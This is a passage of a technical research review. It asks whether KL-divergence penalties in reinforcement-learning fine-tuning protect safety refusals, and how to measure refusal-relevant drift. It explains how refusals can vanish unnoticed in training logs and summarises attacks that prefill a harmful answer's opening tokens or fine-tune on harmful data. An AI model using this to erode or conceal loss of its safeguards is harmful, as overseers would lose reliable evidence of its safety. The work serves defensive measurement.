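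Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. In both cases smaller coefficients gave higher accuracy, which is some evidence that these penalties restrained the policy. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. For Qwen, the average relative gains were 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% and 3.65%, respectively.

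The two stable arrangements also produced different policies. Shah and colleagues measured the forward KL from the starting model at several checkpoints of Qwen and found it lower with k3 in the loss, as expected from a forward-KL gradient. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, was lower with k1 in the reward. Two refusal sweeps with the same coefficients but different estimators could therefore produce different kinds of drift.

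Shah and colleagues recommend unbiased gradients as the default, but this does not suit every algorithm. When *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* put the penalty in the reward under GRPO, training collapsed in all three Qwen3 models tested. This is probably because GRPO then divides the penalty, as well as the task reward, by the spread of rewards, which distorts the objective and gives every token in a response the same share of the penalty. The paper instead proposes computing the advantage from the task reward alone and then subtracting, for each token, β times the log ratios from that token to the end of the response. On the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, this did better than using k3 in the loss on all six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem. On the 4-billion-parameter model, it did better on only two.

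The remedy attributes to each token the divergence that follows it, as the exact gradient for a whole response does. A token-level penalty counts only the token's own log ratio. Zhang and Ba argue for the token-level version when responses are long and rewards are reliable. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to use a search engine in the Search-R1 setting. The average score over seven question sets was 31.2% with GRPO, which uses a token-level penalty, and 10.6% with WARP, an earlier method with a whole-response penalty. But the two methods differ in more than the penalty, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

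Results also differ on which order of the KL divergence works better. In their search experiments, Zhang and Ba got 42.3% with a forward penalty and 36.4% with a reverse one, though an extra term closed the gap. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found the reverse order better for mathematics. None of these studies measured refusals. For a refusal sweep, finding the best arrangement is probably less important than picking one with a known gradient and keeping it fixed in every run.

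### Why equal coefficients are not equal pressures

Published KL coefficients differ widely. DeepSeekMath, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, used 0.04. Zhang and Ba used 0.001 for their search agents, and DAPO has no penalty. A penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 is forty times as strong as one with 0.001 only if everything else in the objective matches.

Implementations differ in whether they sum the penalty over tokens or average it. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, each with a log ratio of 0.01. The sum is 2 nats, so at β = 0.04 the penalty is 0.08, or 8% of the reward for a correct answer. With the average, the penalty is 0.0004, and β would have to be 8 to give the same penalty as the sum. The two penalties differ by a factor equal to the number of tokens in the response, so the gap widens when training makes responses longer.

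Averaging the penalty instead of summing it does not change the balance between reward and penalty within a response, as long as the code treats the reward term in the same way. The original GRPO divides both terms by the length of each response, and Zhang and Ba average both over all the tokens in a batch. An experimenter therefore has to check both terms before concluding that an averaged penalty is weak.

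The scale of the reward affects the penalty's relative weight under the plain objective, but not under GRPO if the penalty is in the loss. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so doubling them leaves the advantages unchanged. The penalty's relative weight still varies with the success rate, as the previous section described. The experiments by Shah and colleagues had no such division, so with a β of 0.05 the penalty's weight relative to the reward stayed at 0.05 throughout.

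Old samples also change the pressure. The calculations above assume on-policy samples, which come from the current policy. Many systems make several updates from one batch, or let some machines generate text while others train, so the samples come from a slightly older policy. In the extreme case where all the samples in the "Sure" and "Sorry" example came from the starting policy, k1 would average −0.37 nats and k3 would average 0.27, while the true divergence would still be 0.51.

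An average over samples from an older policy can be corrected by weighting each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. GRPO applies this weight to the reward term, but *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* points out that the usual penalty in the loss omits it. With k1 in the loss, unweighted old samples also mean that the average gradient is no longer exactly zero. It makes the model less likely to repeat whatever the older policy wrote, regardless of the reference model.

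Shah and colleagues found that old samples worsened the instability from k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward. When they trained Qwen3-4B on a number puzzle with a deliberate lag between sampling and training, training was unstable without a penalty. With β = 0.005, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss each stabilised it. In a refusal sweep with a similar lag, the run at β = 0 may therefore differ from the others in stability as well as drift.

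### Which tokens the penalty covers

The penalty, like the reward term, should skip the passages that a search agent retrieves. The current policy and the reference policy assign different probabilities to the tokens in these passages, so including them would change the penalty. If 500 retrieved tokens had an average log ratio of 0.01, they would add 5 nats to the total, more than twice as much as the 200 tokens in the earlier example. Applying the penalty to them in the reward would discourage searches that return certain kinds of text, while applying it in the loss would train the model to predict documents as the reference does.

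Code for search agents excludes search results with a mask, a list that marks which tokens count. Zhang and Ba apply this mask to the RL loss. If the KL penalty is part of the reward, the code needs to apply the mask there too. For a coding agent, the mask would exclude compiler messages and test results.

One penalty with one coefficient usually covers everything the model writes, so reasoning, tool calls and the final answer all count with equal weight per token. Reasoning tends to be the longest part and can contribute most of the total. A decision to call a tool, however, may depend on a single token. If the probability of opening a search rises from 0.1 to 0.99, that token's log ratio is 2.29, but averaged over a 300-token response it adds less than 0.008 nats per token. A policy can therefore acquire a strong habit of calling a tool first while its average KL per token hardly changes,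 which matters for the hypothesis that tool habits cause refusal loss.

The coefficient could differ between kinds of token. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in June 2026 that a penalty on reasoning tokens can change what a model writes in its reasoning without removing the behaviour it has learned. In the refusal experiment, reasoning that still resembles the starting policy's is therefore poor evidence that the model's actions do too. Recording the KL separately for reasoning, tool calls and answers is safer, even if the penalty treats them alike.

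### Checking that the coefficient moved the policy

Before comparing refusals, an experimenter should confirm that the runs had different and constant coefficients. Some training code adjusts β during training to hold the KL near a target, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes as common in RL with a reward model. The value in the configuration file is then only a starting point, and runs that begin with different coefficients may end with similar ones. The experimenter can either turn off the adjustment or vary the target instead.

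The listed settings should also include which estimator the code uses and whether it goes in the reward or the loss. In VeRL, a widely used training library, these are separate options, so it is easy to change one and overlook the other. Checking the logged KL will not catch a mistake. With k1 in the loss, the logged value is a correct estimate of the divergence even though the penalty does nothing to reduce it.

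A direct test of the penalty is to train on it alone, by taking a checkpoint that has already drifted (for example, from the end of a run at β = 0), setting every reward to zero and continuing training against the starting policy. Drift should fall. The test needs a drifted checkpoint because the starting policy has no divergence to reduce. In a small version of this test by Tang and Munos, correct gradient estimates reduced the divergence as expected, k3 in the loss reduced it more slowly, and k1 in the loss increased it.

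A run with a very large coefficient is another useful check. If the code applies the penalty to whole responses and does not divide by the spread of rewards, a search agent that starts with a 20% success rate should end at about 40% when the coefficient β is 1, or about 45% with a forward KL penalty. If the agent reaches 90%, the penalty is much weaker than it should be at that coefficient, perhaps because the code averages it over tokens.

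After training, the experimenter should measure drift again in the same way for every run, without relying on the training logs. This requires generating new responses from each final policy, using the same prompts and sampling temperature, and summing the log ratios between that policy and the original starting policy over each response. The reference must be the starting policy because the KL from a reference that slowly follows the policy, like the one Zhang and Ba use, can stay small while total drift grows. Estimates from single sampled tokens are noisy. Top-k KL can reduce the noise by computing most of the divergence exactly from the most likely tokens.

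Drift should increase as the KL coefficient β falls, and it should differ more between values of β than between repeated runs at the same value. Otherwise, the sweep has not varied drift, and differences in refusal between its runs need another explanation.

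## Why drift measured on training samples can miss refusals

A model can lose all its refusals while the KL divergence in its training logs barely changes. The logged figure is an average over the training prompts, which may include few or no harmful requests. The usual estimate also uses responses sampled from the current policy, so once the policy has stopped refusing, the calculation includes no refusals.

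### Harmful requests are rare among training prompts

Suppose that the starting policy refuses a certain request 95% of the time and the trained policy never refuses it. All the trained policy's responses then belong to a group that had a total probability of 0.05 at the start, so the drift on that request is at least ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. It will be higher if the two policies also word their compliant answers differently. A fall from 95% to 50% costs at least

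0.5 × ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05) ≈ 0.83 nats.

If such requests make up 1 in 1,000 training prompts, losing every refusal adds 0.003 nats to the average drift. The search agent in the earlier example drifted 1.6 nats just by learning to answer a trivia question, so nobody would notice an extra 0.003 in a training log. At β = 0.04, losing the refusals would lower the average objective by 0.00012, where a correct answer is worth 1.

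A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that improves its trivia answers can also change how it responds to a request for a weapon. When only one training prompt in a thousand is harmful, the KL penalty on that prompt has little weight against the rewards from the other 999. This rarity would not matter to an ideal learner that could choose its behaviour on each prompt separately. Every response to a harmful request earns the same task reward, so even a tiny penalty would be enough for that learner to keep the refusals.

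*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) describes this kind of interference between harmful and harmless prompts. Kim and Kumar rewarded a small reasoning model for considering harmful ideas in its reasoning and then giving a safe answer. In an early version, the answers soon became safe, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. Kim and Kumar attribute this side effect to both kinds of prompt sharing one KL budget.

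If the training prompts include no harmful requests, the penalty can protect refusals only indirectly, because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts. An update that barely changes its answers to training prompts, such as trivia questions, may also barely change its other responses. But if two updates have the same effect on the trivia answers and only one removes refusals, the penalty is the same for both. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work for a similar warning that limiting average KL may not prevent harmful changes on rare, adversarial or unfamiliar inputs.

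### The policy cannot sample refusals it has stopped producing

Adding harmful requests to the training prompts solves only part of the problem. The next table shows the smallest possible divergence, in each direction between the two policies, on a request that the starting policy refuses 95% of the time.

| Trained policy refuses | KL with trained policy first (nats) | KL with starting policy first (nats) |
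|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 2 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 2.98 | 6.36 |
| 1 time in 1,000,000 | 3.00 | 12.93 |

The usual penalty measures the KL divergence with the trained policy first, and this divergence levels off at 3.0 nats as refusals become rarer. Its value is almost the same for a policy that refuses once in a thousand attempts and one that refuses once in a million. The forward KL, which puts the starting model first, keeps rising, but estimating it requires refusals, and the trained policy hardly ever produces one.

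Even the usual order can give a misleading estimate in practice. When the policy refuses once in a thousand attempts, almost a third of the average k3 estimate comes from that one refusal. A batch without a refusal gives 2.04 nats instead of 2.98.

A run learns only from the responses it samples. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that the probability of any other response changes only indirectly, either because probabilities must add up to 1 or because the model generalises from similar responses. They are concerned with bad responses that have become rare, but the same applies to refusals.

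Rewarding refusals would not easily bring them back either, because GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, calculate how often a group contains both safe and unsafe responses. If the policy responds safely with probability p and each group has G attempts, the chance is

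1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If a policy refuses with probability p = 0.001, the chance of at least one refusal in eight attempts is about 0.8%. If p is one in a million, the chance is about 0.0008%. The drift is almost identical in the two cases, but GRPO would have about a thousandth as many opportunities to relearn refusals with the second policy.

### What refusal-context drift guarantees

Drift on a harmful request does limit how much the refusal rate on that request can change. Let b be the starting policy's refusal rate and a the trained policy's. Pinsker's inequality gives

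|a − b| ≤ √( drift / 2 ).

*ThinkSafe* (2026) derives the inequality by dividing all possible responses into two groups, which here can be refusals and everything else. As with success and failure earlier, the full KL divergence is the two-outcome sum plus a remainder for changes within each group. The remainder is never negative, so the two-outcome sum is a lower bound on the full divergence, and the figures of 3.0 and 0.83 nats above are therefore minimums.

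We still need to show that the two-outcome sum is at least 2(a − b)². At a = b, the sum and its slope are both zero, as are those of 2(a − b)². The sum's second derivative with respect to a is 1/(a(1 − a)), which is at least 4, while that of 2(a − b)² is 4. The sum therefore rises at least as fast as 2(a − b)² on either side of b, and rearranging gives Pinsker's inequality.

A drift of 0.02 nats on a request thus allows a change of at most 10 percentage points in its refusal rate, and 0.08 nats allows at most 20. From 2 nats upward, the inequality allows any change. When the starting rate is known, the two-outcome sum gives a tighter limit. If the starting policy refuses 95% of the time, a drift of 0.08 nats allows a fall of about 11 points. The inequality also holds for averages over a set of requests, because the average of the square roots can't exceed the square root of the average.

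*TMS* (2026) proves a similar result for any score between 0 and 1, with a bound twice as loose, and uses it to explain why KL from the starting model predicts forgetting. However, the KL in the theorem is averaged over the same held-out prompts used to compute the score, so the theorem does not cover KL measured on the training task.

Low task drift does not guarantee that a policy still refuses harmful requests. A policy could behave exactly like the starting policy on every trivia question, and so have zero task drift, yet comply with every harmful request.

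If harmful requests make up a share s of the training prompts, average drift D limits refusal loss only very weakly. All of the drift could come from the harmful requests, so drift on them could be as high as D/s. With s at 1 in 1,000, guaranteeing that the refusal rate falls by no more than 10 percentage points would require an average drift of at most 0.00002 nats, which would rule out learning almost anything. Drift on the training task may still predict refusal loss in practice, as it does for forgetting in some experiments, but that would depend on how neural networks generalise.

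The guarantee also no longer holds when the prompt format changes. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a safety instruction in its prompt and tested it without one. One of their comparison runs used GRPO with the same instruction and a KL penalty. Such a penalty limits drift when the instruction is present, but the model could drift much further when the instruction is absent. Similarly, limiting drift in plain conversation does not guarantee a limit when the model acts as an agent with tools.

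For long responses, even drift measured on the right prompts may not limit how much the refusal rate can change. If the drift averages 0.01 nats per token, a 300-token response has a total drift of 3 nats. With that much drift, the inequality allows any change in the refusal rate, though only the wording may have changed. But if the first five tokens settle whether a response is a refusal, the inequality can be applied to the drift over those five tokens alone, which may be much smaller and so give a tighter limit.

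### Why a few opening tokens can decide a refusal

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

Qi and colleagues tested how much these openings matter by imposing them on base models, which had no safety training. The base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions with no imposed opening, but to only 2.1% when its response had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, and a base model has already learned this pattern from ordinary writing.

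Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answered harmful instructions on its own, but it did so 42.1% of the time when Qi and colleagues started its response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 51.5% of the time with the first ten. They also computed the KL divergence between the chat and base models at each token of harmful answers. It was far higher at the first few tokens than later on, so safety training had mostly changed how responses begin, which they call shallow safety alignment.

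Further training can undo such a change quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. The fine-tuned model again diverged most from the original chat model at the first tokens. But this was supervised training on harmful data, so it doesn't establish that outcome-rewarded RL changes the same tokens.

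Later work has largely accepted this account for ordinary chat models. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes the first few tokens as decisive and lists earlier defences that protect the first two or the first five. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that a model continues to detect harm internally deep into a harmful response, so its opening words can lead it to comply without removing this ability. Inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn makes the detection easy to read from the model's internal state, and it becomes clearer as the response goes on.

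Training can also make a model decide later whether to refuse. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond. The divergence between this model and its unaligned counterpart is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token where the model states its decision, and then fades. Kim and Kumar's reasoning model can switch to refusing even later. In one example, it works through how to blackmail someone before concluding that it should decline. Such late reversals seem uncommon without special training. In four other open reasoning models that Kim and Kumar tested, the reasoning mostly stayed safe, and when it became harmful, the answer tended to be too.

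Averaging drift over a long response hides a lost refusal, just as it hides a new tendency to call a tool first. Over a 3,000-token trajectory, the 3.0 nats from a refusal lost at the first token average only 0.001 nats per token. Small wording changes averaging 0.005 nats per token would add 15 nats, five times as much as the lost refusal.

Code that averages the penalty over all tokens in a batch also gives short responses less weight. If 1 in 1,000 prompts is a harmful request that receives a 100-token response, and every other prompt leads to a 3,000-token trajectory, only about 1 token in 30,000 comes from a response to a harmful request.

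### Measuring refusal-context drift

A better measurement begins with a fixed probe set of harmful requests that the starting policy refuses. The experimenter keeps these requests out of training and, if possible, takes them from a different source than the training data.

*C-Instrument* (2026) reports an RL run in which an in-house test missed a loss of refusals. RL reduced unnecessary refusals on XSTest, a public benchmark, from 22.4% to 12.8%. The in-house measure of under-refusal (answering requests that the model should refuse) barely changed, but under-refusal rose on every slice of two independent test sets, most of all on adversarial prompts.

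Each request should appear both in plain conversation and with tools available, and the measurement should compare the trained policy with the starting policy in the same format. Rodríguez and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused at rates of 94.1% in conversation and 9.6% with tools. If the starting policy refused a request at those rates, losing every refusal would require a drift of at least 2.8 nats in conversation but as little as 0.1 nats with tools. The same amount of drift can therefore reflect very different losses of refusal in the two formats.

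For a reasoning model, the experimenter should also use the same reasoning setting for the starting model and the trained model. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with thinking mode off and on. The 1.7-billion-parameter version gave unsafe answers 31.7% of the time with thinking off and 40.8% with it on, although the weights were the same. If the starting and trained models were tested in different modes, the effect of the mode would look like an effect of training.

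Before RL begins, the experimenter can sample several responses to each probe request from the starting policy and save them. After training, the experimenter computes the probability of each saved response y under both policies. The average of ln( π_start(y)/π(y) ), where π is the trained policy, estimates the forward KL. Because the trained policy doesn't have to produce a refusal itself, this method can detect a loss of refusals that the trained policy's own samples would miss. It can also distinguish a refusal that has become rare from one that has practically disappeared.

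The average should include any compliant responses from the starting policy, because the forward KL covers all of that policy's responses. A separate average over only the saved refusals is more sensitive to refusal loss. Both averages can be high when the trained policy still refuses but in different words. If it has replaced "I cannot" with "I'm unable", the saved refusals may become very unlikely while the refusal rate stays the same. The experimenter therefore needs to sample new responses and count the refusals.

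**Full token distributions.** At each point in a response, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Comparing these distributions between the two policies gives the exact KL for the next token, including the contribution of a refusal word that neither policy sampled. This is practical for a small measurement. With 330 requests, five positions and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each policy's probabilities take up about one gigabyte.

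A top-k estimate needs less memory, but the result depends on which policy's top tokens it uses. In the two versions by Zhang and Ba, the usual KL uses the k most likely tokens under the policy that generated the text, while the forward KL uses the k most likely under the reference policy. If "Sorry" is still among the reference policy's top k first tokens but no longer among the trained policy's, the usual version counts it only when it is sampled, while the forward version computes its contribution exactly.

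At the first token, the full distribution covers both refusals and compliant answers, because both start from the same prompt. Each later distribution also depends on the response so far. If the sampled responses all comply, the measurement doesn't show how the trained policy would continue a refusal. The experimenter should therefore compute the token distributions along both the trained policy's new responses and the starting policy's saved responses.

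Experimenters can report drift over the tokens that are likely to decide whether the model refuses, such as the first five, next to drift over the whole response. One token may be too few, since "I cannot help" and "I can help" both start with "I". For a reasoning model, they should also report drift separately for the tokens at the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer, and for an agent, the token that opens the first tool call. They should choose these positions before comparing the runs, so that they can't pick whichever position happens to fit the drift hypothesis.

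Some evidence suggests that drift is informative when measured on relevant prompts. Kini and colleagues compared reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from, using prompts that test safety, privacy, bias and similar qualities. Larger KL divergences on these prompts often accompanied larger losses in those qualities. But the models also differed in training data and method, so the comparison can't establish that drift caused the losses.

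Some of those changes made the models refuse more. When asked for simple moral judgements, the models trained by supervised learning on reasoning refused 82.73% of the time, compared with 0.52% for the original models.

### Applying the penalty to selected prompts

If penalising drift on task prompts does not protect refusals, a developer can add harmful requests to training and penalise drift on those. In the closest published method, Chen and colleagues did the reverse because they wanted to make models safer. They trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and applied the KL penalty only to benign prompts, so the models could change freely on harmful requests while staying close to their earlier behaviour on benign ones.

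In a test on Qwen3-8B, removing this penalty from the full method raised unnecessary refusals on XSTest from 1.2% to 6.6%. The average safety error, which combines harmful responses on three benchmarks with those unnecessary refusals, rose only from 1.88% to 2.25%. So, at least in this test, the penalty mainly affected behaviour on the kind of prompt it was applied to.

In outcome-rewarded RL, the selection would need to be reversed, with a strong penalty on harmful requests and a weak one on the task. Copying the benign-only version would leave refusals without direct protection. The harmful requests need no task reward, since the penalty alone can provide the training signal.

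Separate KL coefficients would also help test the drift hypothesis. A developer could let the policy drift far on trivia questions while holding it close to the starting policy on a set of harmful requests. Refusals on that set would be almost guaranteed to survive, because Pinsker's inequality limits how much their probability can change when the KL divergence is small. A more informative test would use harmful requests outside that set, both in conversation and with tools. If refusals survived on those requests despite large drift on the trivia task, then task drift alone could not be enough to cause refusal loss. If they disappeared, the penalty had protected refusals only on the requests it covered.

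Once the policy has stopped refusing, a penalty based on its own samples has no refusals to reinforce. Chen and colleagues avoid a similar problem by also training the model to imitate a stored safe response to each harmful prompt. In their tests, this raised the share of safe responses during training from 24.34% to 49.74%. Training on responses saved from the starting policy would follow the gradient of the forward KL, so saved responses could be used for training as well as measurement. The requests used for each must be different, or the probe set will show only that the model has learned its training examples.

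Another option is to protect selected tokens. Qi and colleagues tested a form of supervised fine-tuning that strongly restricted changes to the first five tokens and allowed much more change to later ones. When Llama-2-7B-Chat learned to summarise dialogues, the restriction reduced harmful responses from 23.4% to 3.2%, while the summary score fell only from 51.7 to 50.1. Accuracy on mathematics fell more, from 41.7% to 37.4%, but a Gemma model showed no such loss. This approach depends on knowing which tokens determine whether the model refuses, which is harder when the model reasons before it answers.

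Zhao and colleagues study a related problem, which is how to make rare bad responses even rarer. They train a second language model to search for low-scoring responses that the main model might still produce, then lower the main model's probability of giving them. In a small experiment with two-token completions, they could calculate the exact probability of offensive output. Standard RL reduced this probability quickly at first but then made little progress, because the main model rarely sampled an offensive completion. The search method kept reducing it and obtained nearly the same average reward.

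In a refusal experiment, a search model of this kind could look for compliant answers to harmful requests while the trained policy still refuses almost every time. This might reveal a weakening before it shows in the refusal rate. But the search model would need a score for harmfulness, which a task reward does not provide. Each training step in Zhao and colleagues' method also took roughly twice the computation. And the model searches only among responses to the prompts it receives, so it cannot find harmful requests missing from the probe set.

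## Whether drift on the task predicts losses elsewhere

Low drift on the task cannot guarantee that refusals survive, but it could still predict their survival in practice if models that change a lot on the task also tend to change a lot elsewhere. The best evidence for this comes from research on forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised and RL runs lie on a single curve when forgetting is plotted against drift. A second group found a much looser relationship in its own experiments.

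### One curve for several training methods

Shenfeld and colleagues asked why RL damages a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. In the supervised runs, the model learned to imitate correct answers, written by DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and by GPT-4o for chemistry. The RL runs used GRPO with a 0/1 reward. The researchers measured forgetting as the drop in scores on six benchmarks of common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

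The experimenters trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and schedules, and measured the resulting drift rather than setting it directly. None of the language-model runs had a KL penalty. As the RL runs became more accurate on the new task, their benchmark scores hardly changed. The supervised runs' scores fell a lot, most clearly in mathematics. For the language models, a quadratic curve of forgetting against task drift, with the starting policy as the first argument of the KL divergence, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71).

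Training language models to convergence hundreds of times would cost too much, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a toy task, ParityMNIST. A small network sees a handwritten digit and answers with a digit, which counts as correct if both are even or both are odd. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network first learned this task together with a second one, naming items of clothing in pictures. The researchers then fine-tuned it on only the digits and measured forgetting by how much worse it became at naming clothing. With about 500 runs per training method, counting checkpoints, the quadratic curve had an R² of 0.96.

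Drift alone can predict forgetting only if supervised training and RL follow the same curve of forgetting against drift. In the toy task they did, so once drift was known, the method added almost nothing to the prediction. Two sets of supervised labels also gave the same forgetting at the same drift, although their trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting differed. One set labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The other chose at random between 0 and 4 for even digits and between 1 and 5 for odd digits.

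This argument is more convincing where the RL and supervised runs drifted by similar amounts. But the RL runs generally drifted much less, and a smooth curve can pass through two separate clusters of points even if drift predicts little within either cluster. This is probably less of a problem for the toy task, because its learning rates covered a wide range and its points include checkpoints from the middle of training.

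Shenfeld and colleagues also tried other predictors on the toy task:

| Predictor of forgetting | R² |
|---|---|
| KL, starting policy first | 0.96 |
| KL, trained policy first | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of the change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Distance between outputs predicted forgetting far better than distance between weights. The direction of the KL divergence mattered little here, though it could matter more for refusals once they become very rare.

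A correlation across runs could still arise because something else, such as a high learning rate, increases both drift and forgetting. One experiment on the toy task addresses this by deliberately setting the drift. For each image, taking the starting network's probabilities for the correct answers and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the labels that achieve perfect accuracy with the least divergence from that network.

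If the starting network is shown a 4, it might give each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. Rescaling the even digits' probabilities to sum to 1 raises each to 0.2, and the KL divergence, with the trained policy first, is 0.105 nats. It is 1.71 nats for a policy that always answers 0 and 1.02 for one that chooses at random between 0 and 4. All three policies are always correct. Supervised training on the rescaled "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than RL did, as expected if forgetting follows distance from the starting model. In another test, supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained network reproduced RL's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting, so RL protects against forgetting only through the distribution it arrives at.

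The oracle test is the strongest part of the case, but it has two weaknesses. Shenfeld and colleagues could run it only on the toy task. The oracle labels also preserve the network's existing preferences among correct answers, so they change the direction in which training moves the network as well as how far it moves.

They also offer a proof that, under idealised conditions, RL with a 0/1 reward ends at the perfect policy closest to the starting one, which is the policy the reweighting formula gives as β approaches zero. The proof assumes that each update fits the reweighted distribution almost exactly, but ordinary training takes small gradient steps. In Moya and colleagues' example, such steps let a common correct answer crowd out a rarer one, which is drift the task did not require. So although RL tends to drift little, an experimenter has to check this in each run.

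### A second test of the forgetting curve

Supervised training and RL both make correct answers more likely, but RL uses on-policy data, meaning answers the current policy has just generated. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this accounts for RL's smaller drift. On the chemistry task, a simple algorithm that trained only on the model's own correct answers drifted about as little as GRPO. A method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers drifted about as much as ordinary supervised training.

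Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree about on-policy data but found less support for the distance law. (They are not the group whose benign-only KL penalty appeared in the previous section.) They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Training Llama-3.1-8B on Countdown with GRPO raised its puzzle score by 60.4 points and its average score on other tasks by 0.5. Supervised training on a larger model's answers raised the puzzle score by 25.5 points and lowered the average on other tasks by 36.4.

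To explain this, Chen and colleagues simulate a policy with two bell curves, an "old" one for existing knowledge and a "new" one for the task. Supervised training minimises a KL with the target distribution first, which penalises the policy for missing outputs that are likely under the target. In the simulation, supervised training stretched the new curve and drew probability away from the old one. RL corresponds to the opposite order, and it moved the new curve towards its target while leaving the old one nearly intact. By the time the new curve had gained 0.9 in overlap with its target, supervised training had lost 0.12 of the overlap with old knowledge. When the starting policy had only one curve, RL lost more than supervised training (0.70 against 0.64). RL also began to cause forgetting when the new target was far from where the policy started.

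If refusals behave like the old curve in this picture, task training that never produces a refusal could leave them unchanged. But the picture assumes that the policy can move one part without moving the other. A search agent that learns to begin its response to any prompt with a query would violate that assumption.

Experiments with real models support the emphasis on on-policy data. Supervised training caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but severe forgetting when all the answers came from the starting policy. The second result is hard to reconcile with the oracle test, because correct answers sampled from the starting policy follow the oracle distribution by construction. The model saw at most five answers per question, repeated over two passes, so it probably learned those particular answers instead of the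 distribution behind them. A supervised run that aims at the closest perfect policy can therefore end up far from it.

Chen and colleagues tested the KL penalty by running GRPO with β at 0.05 and at 0. The gains on the task and the losses elsewhere were similar in every case except when Llama models learned instruction following. They conclude that the penalty does not explain why RL forgets less than supervised training. That conclusion is fair, but the result is weak evidence against the drift hypothesis. A coefficient of 0.05 hardly changes the optimum for a 0/1 reward, and the KL values they give are for runs with the penalty, so the two settings may have drifted equally far. There was also little forgetting to prevent. In both Llama models, penalised GRPO forgot most when trained on instruction following, by 3.4 and 1.6 points, and this was the only case where the penalty seemed to matter.

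Their other test compares forgetting with drift across runs, measuring KL in the same direction as Shenfeld and colleagues. Each cell below gives the KL from the starting policy, followed by the average loss on other tasks in percentage points.

| Model and task | Supervised, starting policy's answers | Supervised, larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruction following | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
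| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instruction following | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

GRPO has the least drift and the least forgetting in every row, as the distance law predicts. But of the two supervised methods, the one that drifted further forgot more in only two of the six rows. The correlation between drift and forgetting over all 18 runs is 0.52, so a straight line accounts for about 27% of the variation. Among the six GRPO runs, the correlation is about −0.65, though the losses are so small that this may be noise.

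The effect of a given amount of drift also varied widely between tasks. Llama drifted by 70.6 under GRPO on Countdown and forgot nothing, while Qwen drifted by only 3.0 under supervised training on general knowledge and lost 14 points. Response length may explain part of this, because KL adds up over tokens and Countdown answers may involve long calculations. A sweep on a single task would avoid that problem, but it would compare only RL runs, and the evidence for the law comes mostly from comparing RL with supervised training.

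Chen and colleagues measured forgetting partly on two safety benchmarks, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, chosen because fine-tuning often erodes safety. They report these results only as part of an average over five benchmarks, so a small average loss does not establish that RL left refusals intact. The 3.4-point loss for Llama-3.1-8B could be a small decline on all five or a 17-point fall on just one, and gains on some benchmarks could offset an even larger fall on another.

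### Supervised training that spreads misbehaviour

Research on emergent misalignment is more closely related to refusal loss because the outcome is harmful behaviour. A model that learns a narrow kind of bad answer, such as code with hidden security flaws, sometimes also starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This usually results from supervised training on bad data, so it differs from refusal loss after training on a harmless task. Researchers can still use it to test whether penalising drift on the task can protect behaviour outside it.

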